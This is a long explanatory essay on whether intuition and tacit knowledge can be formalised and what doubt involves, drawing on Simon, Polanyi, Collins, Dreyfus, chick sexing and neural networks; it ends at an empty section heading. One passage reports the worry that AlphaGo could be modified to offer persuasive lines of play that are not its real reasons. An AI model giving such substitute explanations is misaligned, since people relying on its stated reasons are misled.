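# Can intuition be formalised, and what part does doubt play in using it?

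## What do intuition, formalising and doubt mean in this question?

Most people can tell from a few words on the telephone that someone they know well is tired, and they are often right. If the friend asks how they could tell, they can say little more than "you sounded tired", which repeats the judgement without giving reasons for it. People commonly call this kind of judgement intuition. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give the tired voice as an everyday example of an ability they also discuss in nurses, chess masters and fire commanders.

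Such judgements raise two questions. Can anyone put them into a form that others can inspect, such as words, rules, an equation or a proof? And must a person who relies on them also accept doubt? The answers depend heavily on what the words mean. Someone who says that a cook's intuition "cannot be formalised" may mean that the cook cannot explain herself, or that no machine could copy her, and evidence for one claim may not support the other.

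### What counts as an intuition

Greve (2018) compares several dictionaries in *Skill and Scepticism*, an Oxford philosophy thesis, and finds no agreed meaning of "intuition", with senses ranging from immediate knowledge to a mere hunch. For the two questions above, an intuition is a judgement that someone reaches without conscious reasoning and cannot fully justify when asked.

Management researchers use the word in much the same way. Dörfler and Ackermann (2012), in *Understanding intuition*, draw six features from the literature. The process is rapid and spontaneous, and it does not follow the rules of logic, though it need not break them. The result concerns a situation as a whole, and the person cannot say how they reached it but is confident in it without apparent evidence. Mistaken intuitions come with confidence too, and Kahneman and Klein find no subjective marker that separates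 them from correct ones. The definition therefore has to include hunches that turn out to be wrong.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses successfully but cannot fully state. Cyclists know how to stay upright and native speakers know which sentences sound wrong, but most could not write down what they know. An intuition is a single judgement on a single occasion, and many intuitions draw on a person's lasting store of tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that all knowledge rests on tacit knowledge.

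The rabbi and philosopher Michael Abraham (2024) argues in *What Is Intuition?* that it is misleading to call an intuition a feeling, as people often do. In his example, Reuven works for years on a scientific problem and reaches an answer, X. When he describes the problem to his colleagues at a party, Shimon says at once that the answer is obviously X, because he has a strong feeling about it. If Levi had an equally strong feeling that the answer was Y, he would disagree with both of them, and at least one side would be wrong. But if one person is afraid and another is not, they don't disagree, since each only reports a state of mind. Shimon's answer is a claim about the problem that can be true or false, which is why someone can try to prove it or doubt it.

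Feeling may still play a part in how people use their intuitions. Hodgkinson, Sadler-Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Intuition in Organizations*, describe an experiment with four decks of cards. Two decks gave a modest gain in the long run, and the other two gave some large wins but even larger losses. Healthy players began to favour the good decks before they could say which strategy worked, and their skin showed a small stress response before a risky choice. Patients with damage to a part of the frontal brain involved in emotion had no such response, and they kept choosing the bad decks even after realising that the good ones were better. Abraham treats fear as only a sign of information, so that a person unable to feel fear could still understand that a lion is dangerous, and run. The card experiment suggests that such a person might understand the danger and still not run. This finding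 is about what moves people to act, though, and doesn't undermine the distinction between a claim and a feeling.

Instinct and guessing are easier to distinguish from intuition. Hodgkinson and colleagues reserve "instinct" for hardwired reactions such as the knee jerk, which involves no claim, or for the homing of birds. A person guessing a coin toss makes a claim, but has no information about the coin and will be right about half the time over many tosses. Hodgkinson and colleagues also distinguish intuition from insight, the sudden solution that follows a period of being stuck, because a person who has an insight can see the structure of the problem and explain it.

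### Recognition and first assumptions

The best-known psychological account of intuition comes from Herbert Simon's *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992). Simon imagines a woman in Singapore whose friends regard her as an expert cook. When one of them asks how long a dish should stay in the oven, she answers promptly, then adds that she has no systematic rules and that it is all a matter of experience. Simon thinks her explanation is correct. In his account, a cue in the situation gives her access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. He concludes that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". People recognise a friend in the same way. They are aware that they have recognised her, but not of the features that made it possible, and they could not describe those features well enough for a stranger to pick her out.

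Chess illustrates how much recognition can do. According to Simon, a master who plays many weaker opponents at once hardly calculates ahead, yet plays only a little worse than in a tournament. Kahneman and Klein, who adopt Simon's definition for skilled intuition, cite an estimate that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on sight.

Abraham accepts that some intuition is fast, unconscious processing, but he denies that stored experience can account for all of it. His example is a graph of five measurements of the force on a body and the resulting acceleration. A straight line passes through all five points, but infinitely many crooked curves do too, and they give different predictions for a sixth measurement. The physicist chooses the straight line even though the five points give no reason to prefer it, and the sixth measurement often agrees with it. This would be extraordinary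 luck if the choice were only a matter of convenience.

Yitzchak, a reader of the column, objected that scientists had met many laws of simple proportion before, so experience could have taught them to expect another. But learning this from earlier cases already means generalising from them, and those cases also fit infinitely many curves. At some point the learner must bring an assumption that no observation supplied. Abraham gives causality and induction (the assumption that regularities seen so far will continue) as examples, and adds that every chain of proof rests on unproved premises. Intuition, in this second sense, is the source of those first assumptions, and Abraham compares it to a kind of seeing with the intellect.

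The argument gives good reason to think that learners need starting assumptions, but much less reason to think that they get those assumptions by seeing anything. A brain that favoured simple patterns from birth, because doing so had helped its ancestors, would also have the assumptions it needed. Abraham himself tells another reader that the brain's structure contains information that does not come from experience alone.

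Whatever their origin, first assumptions are harder to formalise than quick, unnoticed reasoning. If Shimon ran through Reuven's steps quickly and without noticing, someone could write the steps out, as Reuven did. Abraham holds that first assumptions have no slower, step-by-step version. Simon's cook seems to fall in between. She may have no hidden steps to slow down, but she responds to cues that a patient observer might find.

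### Four meanings of formalising

To articulate an intuition is to put the grounds of one's own judgement into words. The cook might say that she takes the dish out when the edges darken. That may be true, or it may be a rationalisation, a reason she came up with afterwards that did not produce the judgement. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers cannot expect people to explain their decisions accurately. Interviewers who study experts therefore ask about particular incidents and infer the cues from the answers. They did this with nurses who could detect infections in newborns before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first describe how they knew, but the interviews brought out a range of cues.

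Codifying also requires rules that another person or a program can follow to reach the same judgements. Simon describes a standard format for such rules, the "production", which pairs a condition with an action, such as "if these symptoms are present, make this diagnosis". A large set of productions works like an indexed encyclopedia. An expert's honest account may not work as a rule. For example, "cook it until it looks done" is useless to a beginner who doesn't know what done looks like. A rule can also reproduce an expert's judgements even if the expert never had it in mind.

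A model of the judge is an equation or a trained program that someone fits to a person's judgements, using the same information that the person had. Lewis Goldberg did this in 1970, in a study that Kahneman and Klein describe. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The test had eleven scales, so an equation for one clinician looks like this:

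predicted judgement = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

Here x₁ to x₁₁ are a patient's scores, and a statistical procedure chooses the b's to bring the predictions as close as possible to what that clinician said. The equation describes what he concludes from which information, whether or not he multiplies and adds in his head, and he doesn't have to explain how he reaches his conclusions.

Proving the conclusion in a formal system is the strictest of the four. A formal system has an exact language, a list of axioms and rules for deriving new statements, and a proof is a finite series of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Greve opens his thesis with Sherlock Holmes remarking that a person might struggle to prove that two and two make four while being quite sure of it. The proof is in fact short. Write S for "the number after", so that 2 is SS0 and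 4 is SSSS0. Addition has two axioms: a + 0 = a, and a + Sb = S(a + b). Then

SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0

The first two steps use the second axiom and the last step uses the first. A machine can check this without understanding numbers. But the proof assumes both axioms and does not explain why anyone was sure of the sum beforehand. This kind of proof also works only for claims that follow from axioms somebody has written down, and nobody has written axioms that imply a friend is tired.

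Measuring how often a judgement is right is a separate task. It requires a set of judgements and a way to find out the truth about each one, but no access to the grounds for them. A sceptic could note a caller's verdict on a hundred telephone calls, ask the friends afterwards how tired they were, and count how often the caller was right. The psychologist Paul Meehl took a similar approach in 1954, when he reviewed about twenty studies that compared forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with the predictions of simple statistical formulas. A good record can justify trust in a judge who has no reasons to offer, but it gives a rate over many cases and does not explain why a particular case came out as it did. It is also little use for first assumptions, because anyone who expects a past record to hold in future has already assumed induction.

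### Three meanings of doubt

Admitting fallibility means accepting only that one could be wrong, which is compatible with being very confident. A woman who recognises her sister across a table can grant that people sometimes mistake strangers for relatives and be no less sure that this is her sister. Abraham takes this attitude to first assumptions, relying on them without hesitation though he does not regard them as certain. Descartes, by contrast, used "intuition" for a grasp so clear that it left no room for doubt.

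Lowering confidence is a change of degree. When the caller notices that the line is bad, she is about 67% sure that her friend is tired instead of 95% sure. She still has an opinion and can act on it. A fire commander may have to order a crew out of a building when he is no more confident than that in his judgement.

Suspending judgement means giving no verdict, at least for now. Greve illustrates this with the café wall illusion, a pattern of tiles in which parallel grey lines look tilted. One person glances at it and answers that the lines are not parallel. Another suspects a trick, compares each line with the next from end to end, and answers that they are parallel, though they still look tilted to her. Greve therefore separates how things appear from the judgement that they are so. While the second person is still checking, the lines look tilted to her, but she has not judged that they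 are.

Suspending judgement is different from having a confidence of one half, since someone who is half confident that a fair coin will land heads can have a settled view of the odds. Nobody can rely on a judgement while withholding it, so a person who "accepts doubt" in relying on an intuition must be admitting fallibility, lowering their confidence, or both.

### Learning from examples

Simon's productions are rules that a programmer can write by hand, whereas a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI systems, gets its behaviour from examples. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Suppose the inputs are the pixels of a photograph and the output is a score for "cat". The weights start out random, so the first scores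 are worthless. The training procedure compares each score with the correct label, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds with many labelled photographs, the network usually scores new photographs well too, although nobody wrote a rule about ears or whiskers. Kahneman and Klein note that a small child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to name the cues, and this likeness is the main reason people compare networks with intuition. An engineer can print out every weight, which nobody can do for a child, but the result is a long list of numbers that contains no reasons a person could assess.

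Abraham uses the same comparison to describe the view he rejects, that intuition is only accumulated experience. He argues that even a network does not learn from data alone, because people choose the form of the model, the measure of error and which odd data points to discard. A reader who signs as Tirgitz replied that a researcher could choose a network's design more or less at random, train it, and still see it improve on new data. People would then contribute only something very general, such as the assumption that a smooth function connects the data with the prediction. Abraham did not dispute the technical point, but answered that he had meant such general assumptions all along and that someone still has to put them in.

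## Why might an intuition be impossible to state in full?

The nurses who could spot infections in newborns named many of their cues once interviewers asked about particular cases. Longer interviews might have brought out the rest, though several writers argue that some part of a skilled judgement can never be put into words. They disagree about which part, and some of their conclusions go further than their arguments support.

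### Attending from clues to a whole

Polanyi summed up his view as "we can know more than we can tell". The economist David Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why some jobs are hard to automate, since a programmer cannot write instructions for a task that nobody can describe.

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, describes someone who uses a stick to feel her way in the dark. At first she notices the stick jerking against her palm. With practice she stops noticing the jerks and feels the far end of the stick touching a wall. She still depends on the jerks, but her attention has moved from them to the wall. Polanyi calls her awareness of the jerks "subsidiary" and her awareness of the wall "focal", and he finds the same from-to structure in recognising a face, understanding a word and riding a bicycle. His argument goes like this:

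1. A skilled person attends from clues to the whole that they form, and knows the clues only through what they contribute to it.
2. To state the clues, she has to attend to the clues themselves.
3. While she attends to them, they stop contributing to the whole.
4. So she cannot state what she is relying on while she relies on it.

Two familiar examples support the third premise. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring his playing to a halt. The word "table" loses its meaning for anyone who repeats it twenty times while paying attention to the movements of their lips and tongue.

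But the conclusion applies only to a single moment. The pianist can study his fingering on Monday and perform on Tuesday. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, accepts that taking a performance apart can improve it, provided the performer then puts it back together. To show that some clues stay unstated for longer, he cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but they could not say which syllables they were.

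The experimenters could say which syllables mattered, since they had chosen them. In a related study that Polanyi cites, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel, and the researchers observed the twitches by amplifying the electrical signals a million times. In both cases, the performer's inability to put the knowledge into words does not show that nobody could.

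Polanyi argues that knowing the description of a skill does not give someone the skill. His rule for staying upright on a bicycle is that a rider who starts to tip must steer towards that side, in a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of her speed divided by the angle of tilt. At 5 metres a second, a tilt of 6 degrees requires a radius of about 24 metres, and doubling the speed quadruples the required radius. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule. Similarly, a person who puts on spectacles that swap left and right knows exactly what the spectacles do, but still blunders about for days.

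Stating an intuition in full could mean either describing the clues and how they combine, or giving instructions that pass on the ability. Polanyi makes a good case that words often fail to pass on an ability, but his case that nobody could describe the clues is much weaker.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it is hard to state. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated for ordinary reasons, such as secrecy or an expert not realising what a learner needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is hard to state because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in one. Collins thinks that someone could in principle explain the first two kinds. He considers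 the third inexplicable "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may explain it tomorrow.

His best-known relational case comes from the 1970s, when he visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts that no scientist managed it from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact. For example, one wire, the top lead, had to be short. Scientists who copied working lasers got this right without knowing that it mattered. Once someone noticed, scientists could tell each other about it in a sentence.

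Cycling needs more than a sentence, but Collins points out that a robot with much faster reactions than ours might ride by Polanyi's formula. He concludes that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that he has confused the task with a person's knowledge of it, because a robot doesn't change what a cyclist knows or can say. The objection seems right about the cyclist, who couldn't articulate her skill even if engineers built such a robot. But Collins's point bears on whether anyone can codify the skill, and the robot is the right evidence for that question.

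A recent experiment on teaching shows that an observer can add to an expert's own account. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which a young pupil makes a mistake in mathematics and a tutor responds. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model (a neural network trained to produce text), examples of novice and expert responses and had it write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. People who had never tutored mathematics then wrote their own responses to pupils' mistakes. Some used the model's steps, and others used three steps that researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. Each of the five groups had between 85 and 99 people. The steps the model drew from the experts' behaviour narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the steps from the interviews did.

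Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, since the experts knew more than they had told. It supports the reply to Polanyi equally well, because a program that only read the experts' responses put into words some of what they had left out. The result should be treated with caution because GPT-4o also scored responses, although the researchers compared its scores with those of experienced tutors. Its steps mainly captured how experts communicate with a pupil, and the experiment does not show that the steps were complete.

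Collective knowledge is the hardest of Collins's kinds to put into words. In one of his examples, a machine could do much of a master baker's work. Deciding how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable is different, because the people who eat bread set the standard, and it can change. A martial artist could win by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat, but it would not count as a proper move, and again other people decide what counts.

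Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of such shared judgement can be put into words. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, including which papers conferences accepted, which stories editors picked and which jokes readers voted for. They predicted these judgements in three ways. The first used only computer programs that checked features of a text. The second added criteria written in ordinary language, which a language model applied to each text. The third used a network trained directly on the texts and judgements. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the programs and written criteria together captured at least 85% of the preference that the network could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%.

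The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, as Collins's account would suggest, though the correlation was moderate (0.46). Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. They estimated how much their search for criteria might have missed and allowed for it, but the size of the gap still depends on what present methods can find. Even so, most of what the network could predict in these fields could be put into words, including much that people would call taste.

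### The regress of rules

Suppose that an interviewer extracted every cue and wrote a complete rule book. Someone would still have to use it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle built an argument on this point in his 1945 lecture "Knowing How and Knowing That":

1. Applying a rule to a case is itself something that a person can do well or badly.
2. If doing anything well required consulting a rule first, then applying that rule well would require consulting a second rule, applying the second would require a third, and so on.
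3. Nobody can consult infinitely many rules before acting.
4. So people must at some point apply a rule well without consulting another, and no rule book can contain everything that its reader needs.

Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated the problem with a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. All his earlier answers fit the rule "add two up to 1000 and four after that". The teacher can add another instruction, but the pupil could misunderstand that too.

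Polanyi uses a similar argument to defend his claim that all knowledge is tacit or rests on tacit knowledge. A medical student can memorise a textbook's list of symptoms and still not recognise them at the bedside. The teacher may point to them in a patient, but the student still has to work out which feature the teacher means.

The best reply to the regress is that a mechanism can follow a rule without needing another rule for applying it. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit when the temperature falls below 19 degrees. It has no second rule about how to apply "below". The regress stops there because the strip's construction determines when the circuit closes. A nervous system could stop it in the same way. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies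 defined it in 1990, which consists of rules that are represented only implicitly but have a causal effect on what the system does. If that is right, a system can act on a rule that nobody wrote into it and that it never has to retrieve.

This reply explains how a rule gets applied, but not what counts as applying it correctly. If the thermostat's strip is slightly bent, the heating comes on at 17 degrees. The strip still follows the laws of physics, and we call it faulty only because we know what the thermostat is for. Wittgenstein's pupil might likewise be a mechanism that reliably applies a different rule. Collins rewords Polanyi's claim as "strings must be interpreted before they are meaningful", where a string is any physical pattern, such as a line of print.

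The regress argument shows that a text alone is never enough, for addition as much as for cooking. Yet arithmetic is the standard example of something people have formalised, because in practice pupils and machines apply its rules in the same way. So the regress cannot explain why a cook's judgement is harder to write down than a sum. The instruction "Cook it until it looks done" fails because a beginner lacks the particular training needed to follow it.

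### Five measurements and infinitely many laws

Abraham's argument from five measurements, in *What Is Intuition?*, concerns where the rules come from in the first place. It is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose that a physicist pulls a body with forces of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 newtons and measures accelerations of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres per second squared. The straight line a = 2F fits all five results exactly. So does

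a = 2F + c(F − 1)(F − 2)(F − 3)(F − 4)(F − 5)

whatever number c stands for, because at each of the five forces one of the brackets is zero. At 6 newtons the brackets multiply to 120, so the formula predicts an acceleration of 12 + 120c. The straight line (c = 0) predicts 12. If c is 0.1 the prediction is 24, and if c is −0.1 it is 0. With a suitable c, the formula will predict any sixth result at all and still agree with the first five.

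Abraham reasons from this as follows:

1. Any finite set of measurements fits infinitely many laws, and these laws disagree about the next measurement.
2. Neither the measurements nor logic can say which of the laws is true.
3. Scientists nevertheless choose laws whose predictions succeed far too often for luck.
4. So they must have another source of knowledge, a direct grasp of the general law through the particular cases.

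Abraham's main opponent holds that scientists choose the simplest law only because it is convenient, and that the world gives no reason to prefer it. Abraham replies that the chance of a correct prediction would then be zero, since infinitely many laws would be equally good candidates. This does not follow, because no probability distribution gives every possible value of c the same weight. Someone who sees no reason to prefer any law can decline to assign chances at all, rather than give each law a chance of zero. But he still has to explain why so many predictions succeed, and the first two premises are hard to dispute.

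The weak point is the move from "the data do not supply it" to "only insight can supply it". A preference for simplicity can be written down as a prior, which is a set of weights that a reasoner gives to the possible laws before seeing any data. Take just two candidates, the straight line and the crooked curve with c = 0.1. Let the weight halve each time the highest power of F goes up by one. The line has F to the first power and the curve has F to the fifth, so the line starts as the favourite by 16 to 1. Bayes' rule then says how the data should change these odds:

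odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under the line ÷ probability of the data under the curve)

Both laws fit the five results perfectly, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 16 to 1. The preference comes entirely from the prior, which fits Abraham's claim that it must come from somewhere other than the data. But the prior took one sentence to state, and a program can apply it without understanding anything. A sixth measurement of 12 would rule out the curve.

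Someone or something still has to choose the prior, and which law it favours can depend on the quantities used to write the laws. Suppose we replace acceleration by a new quantity, b, defined as acceleration minus 0.1(F − 1)(F − 2)(F − 3)(F − 4)(F − 5). The crooked curve then becomes b = 2F, and the straight line turns into a fifth-power formula. A program that only counts powers would now favour the wrong law by 16 to 1. We find b bizarre and acceleration natural, but the program can't take this into account unless its designer builds it in. Abraham himself remarks that what is simple to one person may not be simple to another.

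Simplicity can also mislead when the quantities are natural. In another of Abraham's examples, a researcher plots children's heights against their ages and finds something close to a straight line. Extending the line far enough would imply that adults never stop growing. The researcher knows that they do stop, and can write that down too. People can state each such correction when they think of it, but nobody has a complete list in advance.

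A first assumption can therefore be stated, but the five points cannot justify it, and neither does a prior. Abraham's argument is an important one about proof and evidence, but it gives little reason to think that an intuition's content cannot be stated.

### AlphaGo's search and its network

Even if nothing in a judgement is unsayable in principle, there may be far too much to say. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues this in an online essay, *Limits to Legibility*. His example is AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo worked partly by search, trying out moves, replies and further moves. A person can follow that part, because each line of play is a sequence of board positions. But the search relied on a neural network that looked at a position and estimated how promising it was, and the estimate drew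 on an enormous number of earlier games. Kulveit thinks that human experts are similar:

1. Mastery often consists largely of an opaque process that sums up experience of very many cases.
2. To follow an argument, a person needs steps that are few and clear enough to check.
3. No short series of steps shows how the opaque process arrived at its verdict from all those cases.
4. So an expert who must argue in checkable steps will leave out the most important part of the judgement or put something else in its place.

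Kulveit worries most about explanations that take the place of the real reasons for an intuition. Someone could easily modify AlphaGo to pick out a few lines of play that agree with the network's estimate and present them as the explanation. These might persuade a listener, but would give only a superficial idea of why the program valued the position as it did. People may do the same when they rationalise. In Kulveit's example, a man feels that a certain productivity system would be bad for a friend. When pressed for reasons, he cites research he saw discussed online. He gives in when the other person points out that the studies are weak, though they were never why he believed it. Kulveit would prefer him to admit that he can't explain the feeling, and to add that it probably comes from meeting a hundred people on courses and that similar feelings have proved right more than half the time.

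That is more honest, but "more than half the time" is not much of a record. If most people abandon such systems, someone who always predicted failure would do as well.

One reader objected that a full search tree is also far too big to read, and that a network is just a long list of arithmetic. Kulveit answered that a person can cut a tree down to a few readable lines of play, but cannot do this with the arithmetic. This seems right about AlphaGo as it stood, but it depends on the tools readers had at the time. Researchers have since looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero, one of AlphaGo's successors.

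A better reply doesn't require anyone to explain the opaque part of an intuition. Two people with conflicting intuitions can each say what they expect to happen, then look for cases where their expectations differ. Another reader noted that AlphaGo could defend a move in this way without giving reasons. A doubter proposes a different move, the program plays on against it, and the doubter loses. She can try a different continuation and lose again. She learns that her move is bad, but has to work out for herself what concept she was missing.

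Go suits this method unusually well because every game ends with a winner. Kulveit applies his argument to disputes about the dangers of AI, where he thinks experienced researchers differ partly in "taste". Readers replied that Go masters have won many games that anyone can look up, while some predictions about AI cannot be checked for years. Where there is no such record, arguments that others can check are one of the few safeguards left. One reader also described how a person could abuse both standards, by appealing to their track record when their argument is unclear and then insisting that only the argument matters when someone criticises the record.

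### Dreyfus and rule-based AI

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned arguments like Polanyi's and Wittgenstein's against the AI research of his time. In the 1960s and 1970s, many researchers expected to build intelligent programs out of symbols and hand-written rules of the kind Simon called productions. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that this would fail. A rule applies only in certain circumstances, so a program has to pick out which features of a situation matter. More rules about relevance would not help, because each would also apply only in certain circumstances. He thought people avoid this regress because they are already at home in a world they share with others and have bodies, needs and habits that make some things stand out.

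Dreyfus later illustrated the problem with programs that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. A programmer could supply facts about menus and bills, but the program would not know whether the waitress wore clothes or walked forwards to the table unless someone had thought to include that too. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also argued that people use rules mainly as beginners, while experts respond directly to situations that resemble earlier ones. They said that a skilled typist slows down if she goes back to the rules she learned. Collins replies that the typist's difficulty concerns only "the way humans work", since a typing machine can follow rules as fast as anyone likes.

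The history of computer chess gives Collins's reply some support, because it shows that a machine can do an expert's task by rules without working the way an expert does. Dreyfus stressed that a master sees at once which part of the board matters, and he doubted that programs could make up for lacking this ability by working through moves one by one. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining around 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that its designers had built from chess knowledge.

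Go and most everyday abilities turned out more as Dreyfus expected. Programmers did not find good hand-written rules for judging a Go position, recognising a face or following a conversation, and progress came when neural networks learned these skills from examples. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about Simon, who held that finding a solution takes only a way to generate candidates and a test that recognises a good one, with rules of thumb that people can state to guide the search. Programs from AlphaGo to AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, support his view of the generator and the test. But their search depends on what the paper calls "valuations no one can state". Chuma and colleagues are promoting their own memory system as part of the remedy, so their wider theory deserves some caution,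 but this description fits how the programs work.

Learned networks also count against part of Dreyfus's case. In a 1988 essay, the Dreyfus brothers suggested that a network would need human needs, emotions and something like a human body to learn to generalise as people do. Language models have no body, yet they easily answer the questions about the waitress. A defender of Dreyfus could say that the models got their common sense from text written by people with bodies, but would then have to concede that a machine can learn much of it from text.

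The networks also run on ordinary computers, which only follow exact rules. These rules cover multiplying and adding weights, not waitresses or faces. Dreyfus was largely right that nobody could write the rules in terms of waitresses and faces, but a rule-following machine still acquired the skill.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) nevertheless defends a strong version of his view. It rejects Collins's account of cycling and argues that tacit knowledge is impossible in principle to write down, however much time the writer has, because the variables in a skill are continuously coupled. Speed, tilt and steering all affect one another at once, so no separate rule about any one of them can be right. This is a good reason to expect a list of independent if-then rules to fail. But physicists routinely write down coupled variables as simultaneous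 equations. A trained network's weights also record such couplings, in a form that another computer can copy exactly, although a person who read the weights would still not learn how to ride.

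## What happens when experts put their intuition into words?

Experiments can partly settle whether a skill can be put into words. Researchers can find out what experts look at when they say they just see the answer, write it down and give the description to people who have never done the job. The psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar did this with professional chick sexers, whom philosophers often cite as people who know something without knowing how they know it.

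### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to pick out male chicks early, because males eat feed and never lay. Outward signs such as the comb appear only after about a month. To sex a chick on its first day, a worker squeezes open the vent under its tail and looks for the bead, a swelling the size of a pinhead. According to *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), professionals can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, and the expert Biederman and Shiffrar watched looked at each bead for about half a second. Five professionals estimated that they needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. The hatcheries kept careful records because they paid by results, so these figures are probably not just boasts.

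Some chick sexers say they cannot explain their decisions. Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), quotes one who attributes many decisions to intuition and recalls a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". The professionals Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed gave more detail. They looked at the bead, and some described male beads as "round" and female ones as "pointy". They also said they matched each chick to one of many "types". One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand.

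Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over 18 published pictures of chicks' genitals without working out how the males differed from the females. Then a newspaper ran a story about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. The researchers watched Carlson at work and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. He circled the bead. By comparing the beads, the researchers themselves worked out how to describe the difference, which is that the male's bulges outwards and the female's is flat or curves inwards. They showed Carlson a sketch of this, and he agreed it was a good guide.

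They put this on a single sheet that took about a minute to read. Readers had to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or just above. A male's swelling would look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's would look flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree.

The experiment used the same 18 pictures, half of them showing males. Thirty-six students and staff at two American universities sorted them by intuition, without learning which answers were right. Only those at one university then read the sheet, and all 36 sorted the pictures again in a new order. The five professionals sorted them once, without the sheet.

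| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

Guessing would give 50%. The novices probably began above that because many assumed that a prominent bead meant a male, which is roughly right.

A good hint should raise scores, so the pictures people got wrong are more informative. Before the novices read the sheet, they and the professionals found different pictures difficult (a correlation of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. All five professionals also misjudged one female whose inward-curving bead looks as if it bulges in the photograph, as someone relying on the bulge would. These results are good evidence that the professionals were using the feature on the sheet, although they come from only 18 pictures and five professionals.

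These results don't show that a minute's reading can replace years of practice. The pictures came from a researcher who had set out to show rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%, both still well below what professionals achieve at work. With a live chick, a sexer can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape, which a photograph doesn't allow. The novices could also take their time and didn't have to handle a bird. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals on the job.

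Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal in this trade. In the 1960s one hatchery paid its sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At 1,000 birds an hour, someone right 99% of the time earned $6.40 an hour, while someone right 90% of the time would have owed the hatchery $26 an hour. Sexers spent much of their long training on the rare types, in which the simple difference may not be visible. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that professionals recognise these by comparing them with remembered examples. They suggest that an album of labelled pictures could teach the rare types much faster, but did not test the idea.

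Horsey argues, by analogy with reading, that experts who "just see" the answer pick out separate features without noticing, rather than recognising a whole. In experiments, readers asked "Is it a flower?" often accepted the word "rows", which suggests that they were turning letters into sounds without being aware of it, even though most adults feel that they take in a word at a glance. Bird-watchers have a similar experience when they identify a distant bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz". Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognised. The bird was a very common species that had lost its tail.

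Horsey also suggests why the skill is so hard to acquire. People learn such features automatically, but only if they see many examples and pay attention to the right part of each. Farmers had handled chicks for thousands of years before people in Japan discovered what to look at in the 1920s. Training directs the learner's attention to the bead, and with practice she stops noticing that she uses it. If Horsey is right, an expert may be unable to report a cue that a teacher once pointed out to her in plain words. His evidence from reading is indirect, because letters are separate items that an experimenter can swap one at a time, unlike the contours of a bead. But his account fits what the professionals told Biederman and Shiffrar. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked their work, and they knew they were looking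 at the bead even if they had never heard anyone describe its curve.

### Interviewing nurses about particular babies

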